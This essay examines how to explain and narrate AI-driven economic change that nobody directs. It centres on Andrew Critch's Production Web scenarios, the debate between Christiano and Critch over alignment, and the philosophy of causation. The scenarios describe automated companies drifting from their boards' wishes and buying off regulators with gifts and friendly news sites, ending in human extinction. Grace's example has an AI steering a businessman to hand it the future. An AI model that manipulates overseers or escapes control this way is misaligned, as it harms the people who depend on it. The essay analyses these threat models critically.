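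Word choice matters especially for shares of economic activity, because every rise in one share is a fall in another. In the garden-tool industry, a writer could say that AI agents' share of orders climbs from 4 to 85 per cent or that the human share tumbles from 96 to 15. The experiment on stock prices can't by itself show that the effect extends to such figures, but if it does, readers of the first version would be more likely to expect the change to continue.

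The writer can avoid the problem by giving the reason along with the figure. "Firms switch to AI agents because they then pay 8 per cent less for steel" has no metaphor in it, and the reader can infer from it that the trend would stop when the saving disappears or every firm has switched.

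## Can a process that nobody directs be the cause?

In the garden-tool industry, firms switch to AI agents because their rivals pay less for steel. A sceptic can object that managers signed the contracts, and that "competition" may only be a convenient name for thousands of their decisions. The case for accounts without a main actor is that the managers may be interchangeable. If the outcome for the industry would have been the same whoever ran purchasing, a reader could know every manager's motives and still not know what that outcome depended on.

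### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* makes this case by telling one story, which Andrew Critch calls the Production Web, several times with different details. In version 1a, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers run a business. The managers find that it can do almost their whole job, including settling conflicts between staff. Companies that keep making decisions without it fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

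The most automated companies negotiate faster than the others and begin to trade with one another. They supply materials, construction and power, and some have robots that can build almost anything. Together they can soon operate without outside companies. One of them develops an assistant that does software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

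People benefit at first. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are harming consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Each company roughly aims to maximise production, but its real objectives are encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can read. By the time everyone agrees that these objectives are bad for people, the companies' facilities are well defended and people can't live without them. Machines don't need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, so these gradually run out and humanity dies out.

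Critch then changes who does what:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that companies automate first | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| Banks | Too slow, so companies switch to digital currencies | As in 1a | Some automate and keep handling the companies' money |
| Governments | Lose track of the companies because there are no ordinary payments to follow | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the others relax their rules or fall behind |
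| Outcome | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down. The governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch wrote all three versions to end the same way, so their agreement isn't evidence that a real economy would behave like this. He suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably already find the market pressure behind them realistic. The versions illustrate the claim that it doesn't matter whether managers or engineers go first. Competitive pressure is strong in all three, so to illustrate that competition matters, Critch would also need a version with weak competition and a different ending.

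### Two explanations of the same disaster

Critch offers two explanations of the extinction. The first is that many agents caused it together, each playing a significant part but none being primarily responsible. The second is that competitive pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded people from control of the world and then from existence. The second explanation is structural, meaning that it cites the arrangement in which agents act rather than the choices of particular agents. Critch thinks the two are compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

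The two explanations suggest different remedies. Someone who accepts the first might try to give every company and AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, while someone who accepts the second might try to reduce the competitive pressure or find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch considers both remedies valuable and perhaps necessary, but says researchers still have to work out how much pressure is tolerable in each industry.

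The second remedy makes sense if the disaster is an agent-agnostic process, meaning that it hardly matters who carries out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still arrives. A friend who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group into eating elsewhere. Critch thinks it could likewise be easier to change the conditions under which all companies and AI systems operate than to stop one of them.

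A process that recovers from disturbances like this probably has a control loop, like a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the temperature drops. In the Production Web, a company that brings back human managers becomes slower and loses business to automated rivals, so the economy returns to its course. For a single company, this is a balancing loop because it counteracts any move away from automation. The economy as a whole also has a reinforcing loop, because each company that automates increases the pressure on the rest. Unlike a thermostat, neither loop needs anybody to set a target.

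A forecaster who has found the loop can therefore predict that companies will replace people without knowing whose jobs will go first.

Some claims that the agents are interchangeable are less convincing than others. In another of Critch's stories, two countries watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if it detects an attack. In one version computers launch the retaliation, and in the other people launch it on standing instructions. In both versions a detector malfunctions and everyone dies. Critch attributes this to the practice of deterring threats with threats, though he accepts that the war is also an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely.

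People don't always follow the instructions they are given. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Historians disagree about how close this came to war, since others would have had to decide whether to launch. Still, it may have mattered who was on duty, because a different officer in the same process might have passed the warning on as real, and a computer with orders to retaliate would have launched.

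### A flask of boiling water

The sceptic could accept all this and still insist that competition doesn't do anything. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit addressed a more general form of this problem in "Program Explanation: A General Perspective" (1990). Pettit later defended group agents with Christian List, but this argument doesn't require anything to be an agent.

Suppose someone heats water in a closed glass flask until the flask cracks. At that moment, a particular molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond. We can explain the crack by citing that molecule or by citing the boiling. The boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would hit hard enough, though it didn't strike the glass in addition to the molecules. If that particular molecule had missed, another would soon have cracked the flask.

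Jackson and Pettit call the explanation that follows the molecule a process explanation and the one that cites the boiling a program explanation. The second term comes from computing. A program ensures that a machine will add two numbers, although the circuits do all the physical work. Similarly, a condition "programs for" a result when it ensures, or makes very likely, that something will be there to produce it.

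Janet Pryce's decision at Dunmore Tools is one event in the garden-tool industry's adoption of AI agents. The 8 per cent saving on steel explains the industry-wide adoption, because it makes it very likely that some manager at some firm will adopt the agents and that the others will follow, even if Pryce does not.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected that a program explanation gives us information about causes without citing one. On his view, the molecules crack the flask, and we learn from the boiling only that suitable molecules are present. Jackson and Pettit concede part of this. They distinguish being causally efficacious, which means producing the effect, from being causally relevant, which means ensuring that something produces it. They claim only relevance for the boiling.

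Causal relevance may be enough for somebody deciding what to do about the Production Web. A cook can save the flask by turning down the heat, without looking for the molecule that would crack it. The comparison is weaker in another respect. Managers, unlike molecules, can read a forecast about their industry, talk to one another and ask for a law. A market condition may therefore make an outcome very likely only as long as the people in the market don't respond to it together.

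### What would have changed the outcome?

Whether competition counts as a cause also depends on what a cause is. An older tradition tied explanation to general laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel with the most influential version of this view, in which we explain an event by deriving it from laws and the circumstances. This standard would rule out most explanations of social change. Nobody has found a law, for example, that competition always drives people out of an economy.

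James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets a more practical standard. Roughly, one thing is a cause of another if, in at least some circumstances, changing the first would change the second or its probability. A barometer falls before a storm, but holding the needle up doesn't prevent the storm, so the reading isn't a cause. Cooling the water does keep the flask from breaking, so the boiling is a cause. By this test, competition can be a cause even if nobody directs it.

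To test a suspected cause, a change must affect the outcome only through that cause. A law requiring every company to keep its human managers might prevent the Production Web, but it wouldn't show that competition was the cause, because it prevents automation directly. A tax that cancels whatever a company saves by automating would be a better test. Companies could still automate, but doing so would no longer let them undercut their rivals. If most of them then kept their managers, competition was probably driving automation.

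The test can give different results for a company and for competition. Suppose that automated companies have 10 per cent of sales and can do without everyone else once they have 80 per cent. If the ratio of their sales to other companies' sales grows by half each year, it will take just under nine years to rise 36-fold, from 1:9 to 4:1.

- If there are ten automated companies of equal size and one gives up automation for good, the others reach 80 per cent between three and four months later.
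- If five of the ten give it up, the delay is about 22 months.
- If all ten continue but a tax reduces the growth of the ratio to 5 per cent a year, they need about 73 years.
- If the tax removes their advantage completely, they stay at 10 per cent.

The result changes if a single company makes up the whole 10 per cent and nobody can copy its software. The growth rate is the same as before, but the outcome now depends on that company, because if it gives up automation, nothing is left to grow.

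The table applies the test to two imaginary worlds. In one, many companies compete as in the Production Web. In the other, a single laboratory is so far ahead that its decisions determine what happens.

| Intervention | Production Web world | World where one leading laboratory decides |
|---|---|---|
| One firm stops | Little change, because rivals take its customers | A different outcome if the firm is the leading laboratory, and little change if it is another |
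| All firms are aligned with their owners | Disputed, because owners may still have to automate or go out of business | Probably a different outcome, because the laboratory's AI no longer pursues goals of its own and much depends on what the owners want |
| A common rule reduces competition | A different outcome if the rule applies everywhere and governments enforce it | More time for the laboratory, but its decision still settles the outcome |

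Nobody has observed these results, which follow from how the two worlds are set up, but they show what evidence would tell the worlds apart. If one company paused and its rivals took over its work, that would suggest the first world. If the rivals couldn't do the work, or stopped as well because they had only been trying to keep up, the company that paused mattered a great deal.

The second row is the hardest to fill in. Critics object that aligned firms would spend their earnings in their owners' interests, so people would still benefit from the economy. The remedy that goes with Critch's first explanation requires more than alignment with owners, because the agents must have strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction, which an owner who only wants a profit may not share.

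The third row requires a rule that all governments share. In version 1c, governments try to regulate the companies, but countries with strict rules lose ground to the others. The slow versions therefore assume that governments fail to agree for years, while the companies are still weak enough to regulate. They might, but the assumption needs its own defence, because it depends on how countries treat one another and not on competition between companies.

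Few scenarios are driven entirely by individual decisions or entirely by a process that nobody directs. The committee's vote in *AI 2027* passes Woodward's test for a cause, because changing two votes changes the ending. But the members hesitate because a rival is only two months behind, and if that rival could easily take OpenBrain's place, their vote would matter much less. A critic of the plot should therefore examine how long the rival would take to catch up and what it would do then, before asking whether the committee members are believable.

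The test also allows for Critch's first explanation. Each company contributes to the disaster even though stopping it alone would change nothing, because Woodward's approach lets us hold other things fixed. If we imagine that rivals couldn't take over a company's customers, stopping that company would make a difference. Without this step, it might seem that no company was a cause, even though the companies did everything that led to the disaster.

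In any real case, many things will pass Woodward's test, including the invention of the software, the savings it offers and the failure of governments to agree. The test doesn't determine which of them a writer should mention. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers who favour this approach like to point out how useful causal information is, but keep such practical matters out of the theory. A scenario writer can't leave them out, because a company director may need to know what one company can do, whereas a legislator needs to know what would change if the rules were different for all companies.

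### Charles Tilly on standard stories

The American sociologist Charles Tilly, who studied strikes, revolutions and the growth of states, thought that people usually choose the wrong causes when they tell stories. He called the usual form a "standard story", and ArtsJournal quotes his mock recipe for one. The writer takes a few characters, either individuals or groups, and confines them to a limited time and place. The characters are conscious, independent and self-motivated, and everything important happens because of what they decide or feel like doing. The writer then follows the effects to an interesting outcome or, better still, starts with the outcome and works backwards.

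Tilly objected that most important social processes don't fit this recipe. Some of their crucial causes are indirect, incremental, unintended or collective, while others arise from how people affect one another or work through the physical environment. Stanley's *Narratives from Major to Minor* (2009) summarises Tilly's complaint as an objection to overly individualistic ideas of cause and effect.

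The Production Web has nearly all of these features. Companies automate in small steps, each in response to the others, and no board intends the result. People eventually die because the land, water and air can no longer support them, not because anyone attacks them. To tell this as a standard story, a writer would have to invent a villain or exaggerate the importance of one chief executive's decisions.

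Tilly's work on European states is a historical example. According to *Charles Tilly* (Castañeda, 2009), Europe's monarchies fought one another over colonies and trade routes and urgently needed money for their wars. Governments in France and England developed ways to collect taxes, unify militias and administer their territories, which led to censuses, passports and customs. The strong nation-state was to some extent an accidental result. A biography of any one king could explain why he went to war, but creating passports was not one of his aims. Some scholars have criticised Tilly for giving war too large a role, so the example is better evidence of the kind of explanation he wanted than of why states arose.

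*Tilly on moving through history* (2016) quotes Tilly's blunt claim that "narrative is the friend of communication, the enemy of explanation". His criticism applies equally to stories about individuals and to stories that treat groups or whole societies as self-contained actors with their own motives. Replacing "the chief executive wanted" with "the market wanted" therefore keeps the standard story and changes only its main character.

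Tilly wanted explanations to start from relations, such as a trade between two firms or an obligation between a ruler and a creditor. He did not accept economic or cultural structures as decisive, and Hogan (2004), in *Charles Tilly Takes Three Giant Steps from Structure toward Process*, suggests that some sociologists would disagree with him for that reason. Tilly would probably have preferred the Production Web's account of trades to the suggestion that they must always end the same way.

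According to Hogan, he still recommended "superior stories" for students, to help them judge the conventional ones. Castañeda reports that he came to see good narratives as the best way to present research, and that in a late book he relied on what he called analytical narratives, which summarise a country's history to find patterns and mechanisms in it. A superior story about the garden-tool industry could still include Janet Pryce, but it would also follow the suppliers that closed because buyers placed thousands of orders elsewhere. Neither she nor anyone else saw those orders as a decision to close the suppliers.

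*Tilly on moving through history* applies Tilly's ideas to a civil rights march that set out from Selma, Alabama, in 1965. The organisers made real choices, such as marching a great distance, and these explain much of what the movement did on the day. The marchers also drew on forms of protest that the movement already knew well. But the organisers' choices don't explain why people marched at all. For that, the essay argues, a reader needs to know about the conditions that gave rise to the movement, including the previous fifty years of race, economics and politics in the United States and the system of segregation in Alabama.

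### When it matters who acts

An account of a process explains an outcome better than an agent-centred plot does if somebody else would have done much the same, but not if the outcome depends on who acts. The test is whether anyone was ready to take each agent's place and would have had the same reasons to act. Dunmore's rivals, for example, were ready to buy AI agents and had the same reason to do so. Nobody was in a position to overrule Stanislav Petrov's judgement before he made it.

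The answer can depend on which outcome a writer wants to explain. The order in which companies in the Production Web automate managers and engineers matters greatly to those workers but doesn't affect whether humans go extinct. In the calculation with ten automated companies, if five give up automation, the result comes 22 months later but still comes. A writer could leave those five out when explaining why it happened, but would have to include them when explaining why it happened so late, especially if governments could have used those months to agree on a rule.

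Companies may drift into a Production Web whoever runs them, but somebody has to propose a common rule to prevent this, negotiate it with governments that would gain by staying out, and get it through a legislature, perhaps by one or two votes. A history of a world that avoided the Production Web might therefore need a protagonist, even if a history of the disaster would not.

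## What do accounts without actors leave out?

In Critch's Production Web story, companies use up humanity's water and oxygen, although nobody wants this and the companies still have shareholders and boards. A story about a process rather than a villain has to explain how people reached an outcome that none of them wanted. After Critch published his stories on 31 March 2021, other AI researchers argued in the comments that he had not explained this.

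### Why would a company kill its shareholders?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the software in the stories was misaligned in the ordinary sense, because it didn't pursue its owners' goals. If she is right, the Production Web is mainly a story about badly built AI, and competition explains much less than Critch suggests. Critch asked which decision in the stories showed that the software was misaligned.

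Paul Christiano, who had written his own story about AI systems that make the figures look good, argued further that a company aligned with its shareholders would automate as fully as its rivals, trade with them and produce just as efficiently. It would differ only in giving the proceeds to its shareholders. He asked Critch at what point such a company would start to act against its shareholders. If food and oxygen were running short, for example, its automated chief executive would presumably work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

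Critch answered by describing a step that the stories skip. At first, the board meets regularly with the automated chief executive and corrects its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

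Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks tiny shortfalls can add up. He pointed out that multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, while doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. The comparison holds only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them. That is roughly what happens in his story once the meetings stop, but a board that noticed a problem could bring the meetings back.

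Christiano didn't accept that a system is nearly aligned if it keeps the board content while drifting away from what its members really want. He considered that a central example of misalignment. The disagreement was partly about what "aligned" means, but it affects the remedy. If Christiano is right, better alignment research would prevent the disaster. If Critch is right, boards would still give up some control to keep pace with their rivals, and stopping would require an agreement among them.

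They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano imagined an investor who saves 95 per cent of his income while the average investor saves 99 per cent. He estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the fall is about a third, which helps his case.

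But the saving rate matters a great deal. Christiano gave the current global rate as 25 per cent. If everyone else saved everything, someone who saved at that rate would be ten times richer after the same growth, but with a thousandth of his original share. Christiano thought people could afford to save much more, because keeping them safe and at their present standard of living would cost little compared with such an economy's output.

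Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them. The United States, its allies and China regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Critch replied that he put the chance of a race between two or more cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10 per cent at least, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

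Another commenter suggested a disaster in which the AI systems are mostly loyal. Two governments hand military decisions to systems that are less competent than they seem. In good faith, the systems recommend threats that they will carry out automatically, and this leads to a war that nobody can stop in time. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to receive such authority should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter was less sure, because leaders who had seen the systems do well at other things might trust them too much. This example is a better answer to Christiano's question than the Production Web, but it relies on incompetence as well as rivalry.

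The debate ended without full agreement. Christiano asked why the production-minded parts of two rival economies would cooperate more effectively than their countries do, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese firms would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, and planned another post to clear up the confusion. In a parallel thread, they agreed that people need to be good at both cooperation and alignment. They still disagreed about how reliable AI systems would have to be before companies used them, and Christiano left that question to readers.

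Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the story would be implausible if either the alignment failure or the coordination failure were much less severe. Critch agreed. The Production Web therefore requires both software that drifts from its owners' wishes when they stop checking it and competition that discourages them from checking. The stories describe the competition at length and the drift only briefly.

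### From the market to the boardroom and back

Social scientists have long argued about such missing steps. In the 1980s, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster criticised Marxists who explained an institution by its benefits to capitalism. Even if employers profit when schools teach obedience, that doesn't explain why schools teach it, unless employers influenced the curriculum or some other process kept the schools that suited them. Elster wanted explanations to show how individuals' actions produce the result.

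Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg, two sociologists who made a similar case in the 1990s, divided a full explanation into three steps. Applied to the Production Web, these are:

- Social conditions affect what individuals believe and can do. Rival companies make decisions faster, so board members expect to lose business.
- Individuals act. The board members tell the software to stop consulting them.
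- Their actions combine into a social outcome. Companies that nobody directs use up the land and water that people need.

Critch's original post covers the first step well, and his reply to Christiano adds the second. The third step is still the weakest, because the companies could lose touch with their boards without using up the world's oxygen.

A writer can meet this demand without a protagonist. Scott Alexander's fish farmers have no names, but readers know what each of them gains by turning off his filter and how a thousand such decisions ruin the lake. Managers in the garden-tool industry have a similar reason to act, because they save money on steel.

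### Do people only watch?

An author can explain every step and still portray people as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this criticism, mainly of *Gradual Disempowerment* and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks. He objects that both contain only reinforcing loops, with people looking on as society slides towards catastrophe and hardly anyone organising against it.

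Jedlička thinks such scenarios underestimate how much people's beliefs about events affect what happens. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. People will likewise respond to what they believe AI is doing. When a company dismisses staff, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI was the reason. A scenario built on statistics can easily miss this, because public anger about AI could be high while the number of jobs it has replaced is still low.

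People who share an interpretation can then organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Jedlička sees the start of something similar in strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

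Private life could add people to both camps, since some may grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may resent systems that seem to limit their freedom. Psychologists call the second response reactance, a drive to recover a threatened freedom.

The reaction would also differ between countries. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's protections for workers might soften the shock of job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies introduce AI. Single decisions can also have lasting effects, such as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railways over track width. Other countries' rail networks have their own histories. He therefore expects several futures rather than one worldwide decline.

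Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect extremely powerful AI. For example, they might halt its development before anyone has built it. A forecast of such AI could therefore affect whether it gets built, just as a warning about a bank can cause the bank to fail.

The claim that the scenarios contain only reinforcing loops is too strong for *Gradual Disempowerment*, which accepts that a healthy state or culture can correct a failing economy. Its point about automated policing also suggests why a later revolt might fail. Jedlička notices this argument but thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat conflict only marginally.

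Jedlička's historical examples are also inconclusive. The machine-breakers resisted, but he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. A writer could add such a revolt to a gradual scenario without changing its ending. Differences between countries might not last if those with looser rules grow faster and the others feel they have to follow, as in one version of the Production Web.

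People may also fail to resist because they like what is happening. In the fastest version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, organisations run entirely by software make money by arranging deals between companies. Within a year they build 100,000 free houses a day. They also give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from demanding regulation, and run news sites that praise the new economy. Some religious leaders call it a miracle. Worried officials make slow progress because the software, unlike a pandemic, seems to be doing good. The story ends the same way as the other versions.

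This version explains why people are passive, but the explanation is extreme because most people would have to receive large gifts before they noticed any harm. In the Citrini memo, millions lose income early on. A scenario with mass unemployment and no mass protest needs more explanation than one in which people are given houses.

The protests so far support Jedlička's point that people won't simply watch, but they don't show that people can change the outcome. He says himself that the protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Hunger strikes end, and sabotaging training data affects only the systems trained on it. The 2023 American screenwriters' strike sought more lasting change through rules on how studios may use AI, but it concerned a single industry. Anthropic has called for slower AI development, yet the share of its own research that Claude leads kept rising through August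 2026.

A reaction's effect depends partly on whether it lasts. If every automated company in a Production Web stopped growing for six months and then carried on as before, the web would become self-sufficient six months later than it otherwise would have. A pause can change the outcome if governments use the time to agree on a rule, or if engineers use it to make the software safer. A permanent rule that becomes stricter as automation spreads would be a real balancing loop.

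Jedlička doesn't claim to predict which reaction will win. A government that suppresses a revolt might delay change for decades, and a gradual scenario could unfold as written for years before unrest broke out. He also leaves later research to specify when each social mechanism becomes decisive. His paper therefore gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but weaker reasons to think that people would stop it.

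### How strong is the loop?

Resistance is only one thing that can slow a reinforcing loop. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Citrini memo's spiral of layoffs as a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

Whether a reinforcing loop runs out of control depends on its gain, which is the size of each round of effects divided by the size of the round before. Suppose that AI replaces workers who earned $10 billion a year. They cut their spending by $8 billion, and the businesses that lose those sales cut wages by $6 billion. The second loss of wages is 0.6 times the first, so the gain is 0.6. If it stays the same, the next loss is $3.6 billion, and the total is:

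10 + 10g + 10g² + 10g³ + … = 10 ÷ (1 − g)

With g at 0.6, that comes to $25 billion. The formula works only if g is below 1. At 1, every round is as large as the first, and above 1, each round is larger than the last, so in both cases the total has no limit.

| Gain | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $19.6 billion | $24.8 billion | $25 billion |
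| 0.9 | $27.1 billion | $65.1 billion | $100 billion |
| 1.0 | $30 billion | $100 billion | No limit |
| 1.1 | $33.1 billion | $159.4 billion | No limit |

So a loop can be reinforcing without being a catastrophe. But a loop with a gain of 0.9, which dies out, and one with a gain of 1.1, which accelerates, have fairly close totals after three rounds. An economist who saw only the first year of the memo's crisis would find it hard to tell which kind of loop was under way.

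No real loop can keep a gain above 1 for ever, if only because wages can't fall below zero. The useful questions are what would lower the gain and how much damage would come first. Unemployment benefits, for example, could lower the gain. If workers who lost $10 billion cut their spending by $5 billion instead of $8 billion, and businesses responded in the same proportion as before, the gain would fall to 0.375 and the total to $16 billion.

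Frank Flight's reply to the memo for Citadel Securities mostly lists such brakes. Lichtenberg reports that Flight expects the owners' extra income to return to the economy, because companies reinvest their profits or pay them out, and governments tax them. In the example, if owners spent or invested $5 billion of the $10 billion they saved on wages, total demand would at first fall by $3 billion instead of $8 billion. With the same gain in later rounds, workers would lose about $16 billion in total instead of $25 billion.

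Flight also predicts that automation will become more expensive as it spreads, because replacing many office workers would take far more computing power than companies use now. Suppose a task costs $30 when a person does it and $20 when an AI system does. If a rush to automate raises the price of computing until the AI system costs $35, employers will keep the person. This balancing loop, which the memo lacks, depends on chips and electricity remaining scarce. If manufacturers catch up or AI systems need less computing power for each task, the price falls again and automation resumes.

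New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, and Flight gives this as another reason not to expect a runaway spiral. A slow start gives people more time to adjust, but the curve doesn't determine how far the technology will spread. In the two-sector calculation, AI's share of output rose along such a curve to 99 per cent.

His figures from early 2026 show that the memo's crisis had not begun. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent from a year earlier, and the share of people using generative AI at work every day was surprisingly stable. These figures don't rule out a later crisis, and the memo puts the worst of it in 2027 and 2028.

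Flight argues that in the longer term, higher productivity makes goods cheaper, so people can buy more, and they usually find new things to want. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week for the twenty-first century. He was right about productivity, but people chose to consume more instead of working so little.

The investor and analyst Paul Kedrosky raised a historical difficulty with this. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. Total demand didn't collapse, but most workers gained little from the growth for decades. Allen told the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong that he thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s.

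Flight's reply is therefore strong against an unlimited fall in demand, but weaker against a long period in which owners gain and workers don't. Such a period could happen without a crash or a feedback loop with a gain above 1. It would arguably make a better scenario without a climax than the memo does.

"The Production Web" also pays too little attention to what might slow its companies down. One reader who greatly admired the post complained that these companies always adopt the most efficient method, although large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may object to automation. Critch does mention processes that protect people. Organisations with very good safety records have routines and checks that keep working whoever is on duty, and some industries have had races to raise standards as well as to lower them. His extinction stories would be more convincing if they included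 such processes and showed why they failed.

### Who is responsible if nobody decides?

One of Critch's explanations of the extinction is that many agents contributed and none was "primarily causally responsible", which can sound like an excuse for all of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many officials contribute to a decision that citizens can't find anyone to hold responsible. Accounts of impersonal processes can make this problem worse. For example, a director who has dismissed his buyers would probably prefer readers to blame competition, rather than him, for the loss of their jobs.

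But people can be responsible for a harm without being its main cause. A fish farmer who switches off his filter to save $300 a month costs his neighbours $999 a month, even though he doesn't ruin the lake by himself.

The farmer may still have a good excuse for not running a filter, because if all the others pollute, running one loses him money and leaves the lake hardly any cleaner. That excuse doesn't justify opposing an enforced rule that every farm must run a filter, since the rule would leave him better off too. We can fairly expect him to support the rule, even if he deserves little blame for failing to act alone.

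The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed this idea in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She distinguished blame for a past wrong from a responsibility, shared by everyone who takes part in an unjust structure, to work with others to change it. People who have more power over the structure, or benefit more from it, should generally do more. In the garden-tool industry, a director of the largest firm and a legislator who could propose a rule about trained staff should both do more than a junior buyer.

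Young's approach is weak when a writer uses it vaguely. If everyone in an economy is responsible for changing it, each person can wait for somebody else to start. A scenario needs to show who has enough power to begin and whom they would have to persuade.

Blame for particular decisions doesn't disappear either. In the scene Critch described to Christiano, the board members overruled the software's warning. Competition explains why they were tempted, but they knew about the risk and took it on behalf of people who had no say. The company may also be answerable as a group agent, even if the board's members have changed by the time anyone suffers.

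*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes an example from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts that shows how several parties can share the blame. An AI system offers a businessman, Bob, a plan that makes his company thrive and leaves the distant future to the AI. Bob accepts, although the plan leaves everyone else worse off. This outcome requires both a misaligned system and a man willing to misuse it. Grace adds that legislators or the technology's makers may have accidentally left the decision to Bob. An account that mentioned only economic pressure would leave out all of these parties.

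### Adding decisions to the garden-tool story

The sector version of the garden-tool story has the same gaps. It shows how AI agents spread and why firms adopted them, but nothing pushes back, and no one could have acted. A writer could fill the gaps without bringing back Janet Pryce:

| Stage | What pushes back | Who could act | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year: agents place 4% of orders | Very little, because nobody has come to harm | The trade association could ask every member to keep some trained buyers | Buyers cost money, and steel is easy to get |
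| Third year: agents place 85% of orders | The 45 remaining suppliers raise their prices, so the agents save firms less | A competition authority could investigate how the agents choose suppliers | Tools are still cheap, so customers don't complain |
| Fourth year: steel runs short | Firms try to rehire buyers and accept slower deliveries | The government could pay for training and help firms share the buyers who are left | New buyers need years to get to know suppliers |

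The second column contains the balancing loops. The writer would also have to judge how strong they are, because higher prices from suppliers might cancel a quarter of the saving or all of it. If they cancelled all of it in the second year, the share of orders placed by agents would probably never reach 85 per cent.

The third column lists the decision points. None of them is a climax, since missing a chance in the first year leaves others in the third. But the later chances are worse, because an agreement that would have required a few salaries at the start would later require a training programme that takes longer than the shortage lasts. The original figures don't show this advantage of acting early.

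The last column is the hardest to write, and it is where many gradual scenarios are weakest. The writer has to explain why nobody acted, just as they have to explain the steel shortage. If they can't find a believable reason for the trade association to do nothing, the association should act, and the story may need a different ending.

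## Can readers follow a change that nobody directs?

Some readers may finish the garden-tool story thinking that somebody planned the change, even if the writer explains why the trade association did nothing. The literary scholar H. Porter Abbott argued in "Narrative and Emergent Behavior" (2008) that stories encourage this mistake. He was writing about emergence, in which many small interactions produce a pattern that no participant intends, such as a flock of birds or a new species.

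In *The Rhetoric of Emergence in Narrative*, McAllister reports Abbott's view that nobody can narrate emergence without distorting it, because it consists of "thousands, millions, or even billions of tiny stories". In a flock, for example, every bird reacts to its neighbours while they react to it. A writer who describes the individual birds has too many to keep track of, and none matters more than the rest. Describing the flock as a whole makes it seem to move with a purpose, although nothing at that level makes decisions. Neither approach explains how the birds' movements produce the movement of the flock.

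When nobody directs a change, people tend to explain it with what Abbott calls "the narrative of centralized control", in which a guiding entity directs the mass from outside. Intelligent design applies this narrative to evolution, and the Gaia hypothesis can make the planet sound like a single being that looks after itself.

Scientists can make the same mistake. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lives as thousands of separate cells until food runs short, when the cells gather into a single organism. No cell directs the gathering, but many biologists believed that a special "pacemaker" cell started it. *Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems* recounts the recollections of Evelyn Fox Keller, who worked on the question with Lee Segel in the late 1960s. She recalled that scientists embraced the idea despite convincing evidence against it, because it seemed so natural and explained the gathering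 so easily.

Other scholars have more confidence in stories. David Herman accepts that stories suit events on a human scale, but thinks they can also help people understand much larger processes, for example through allegory or by imagining how things might have gone differently. *The use of narrative to understand and respond to complexity* points out that a story can start and stop anywhere, change its pace and have one character or many, so it suits a complicated organisation. McAllister doesn't dispute Abbott's argument, but notes that people tell stories about emergence anyway, and prefers to ask what purpose each story serves.

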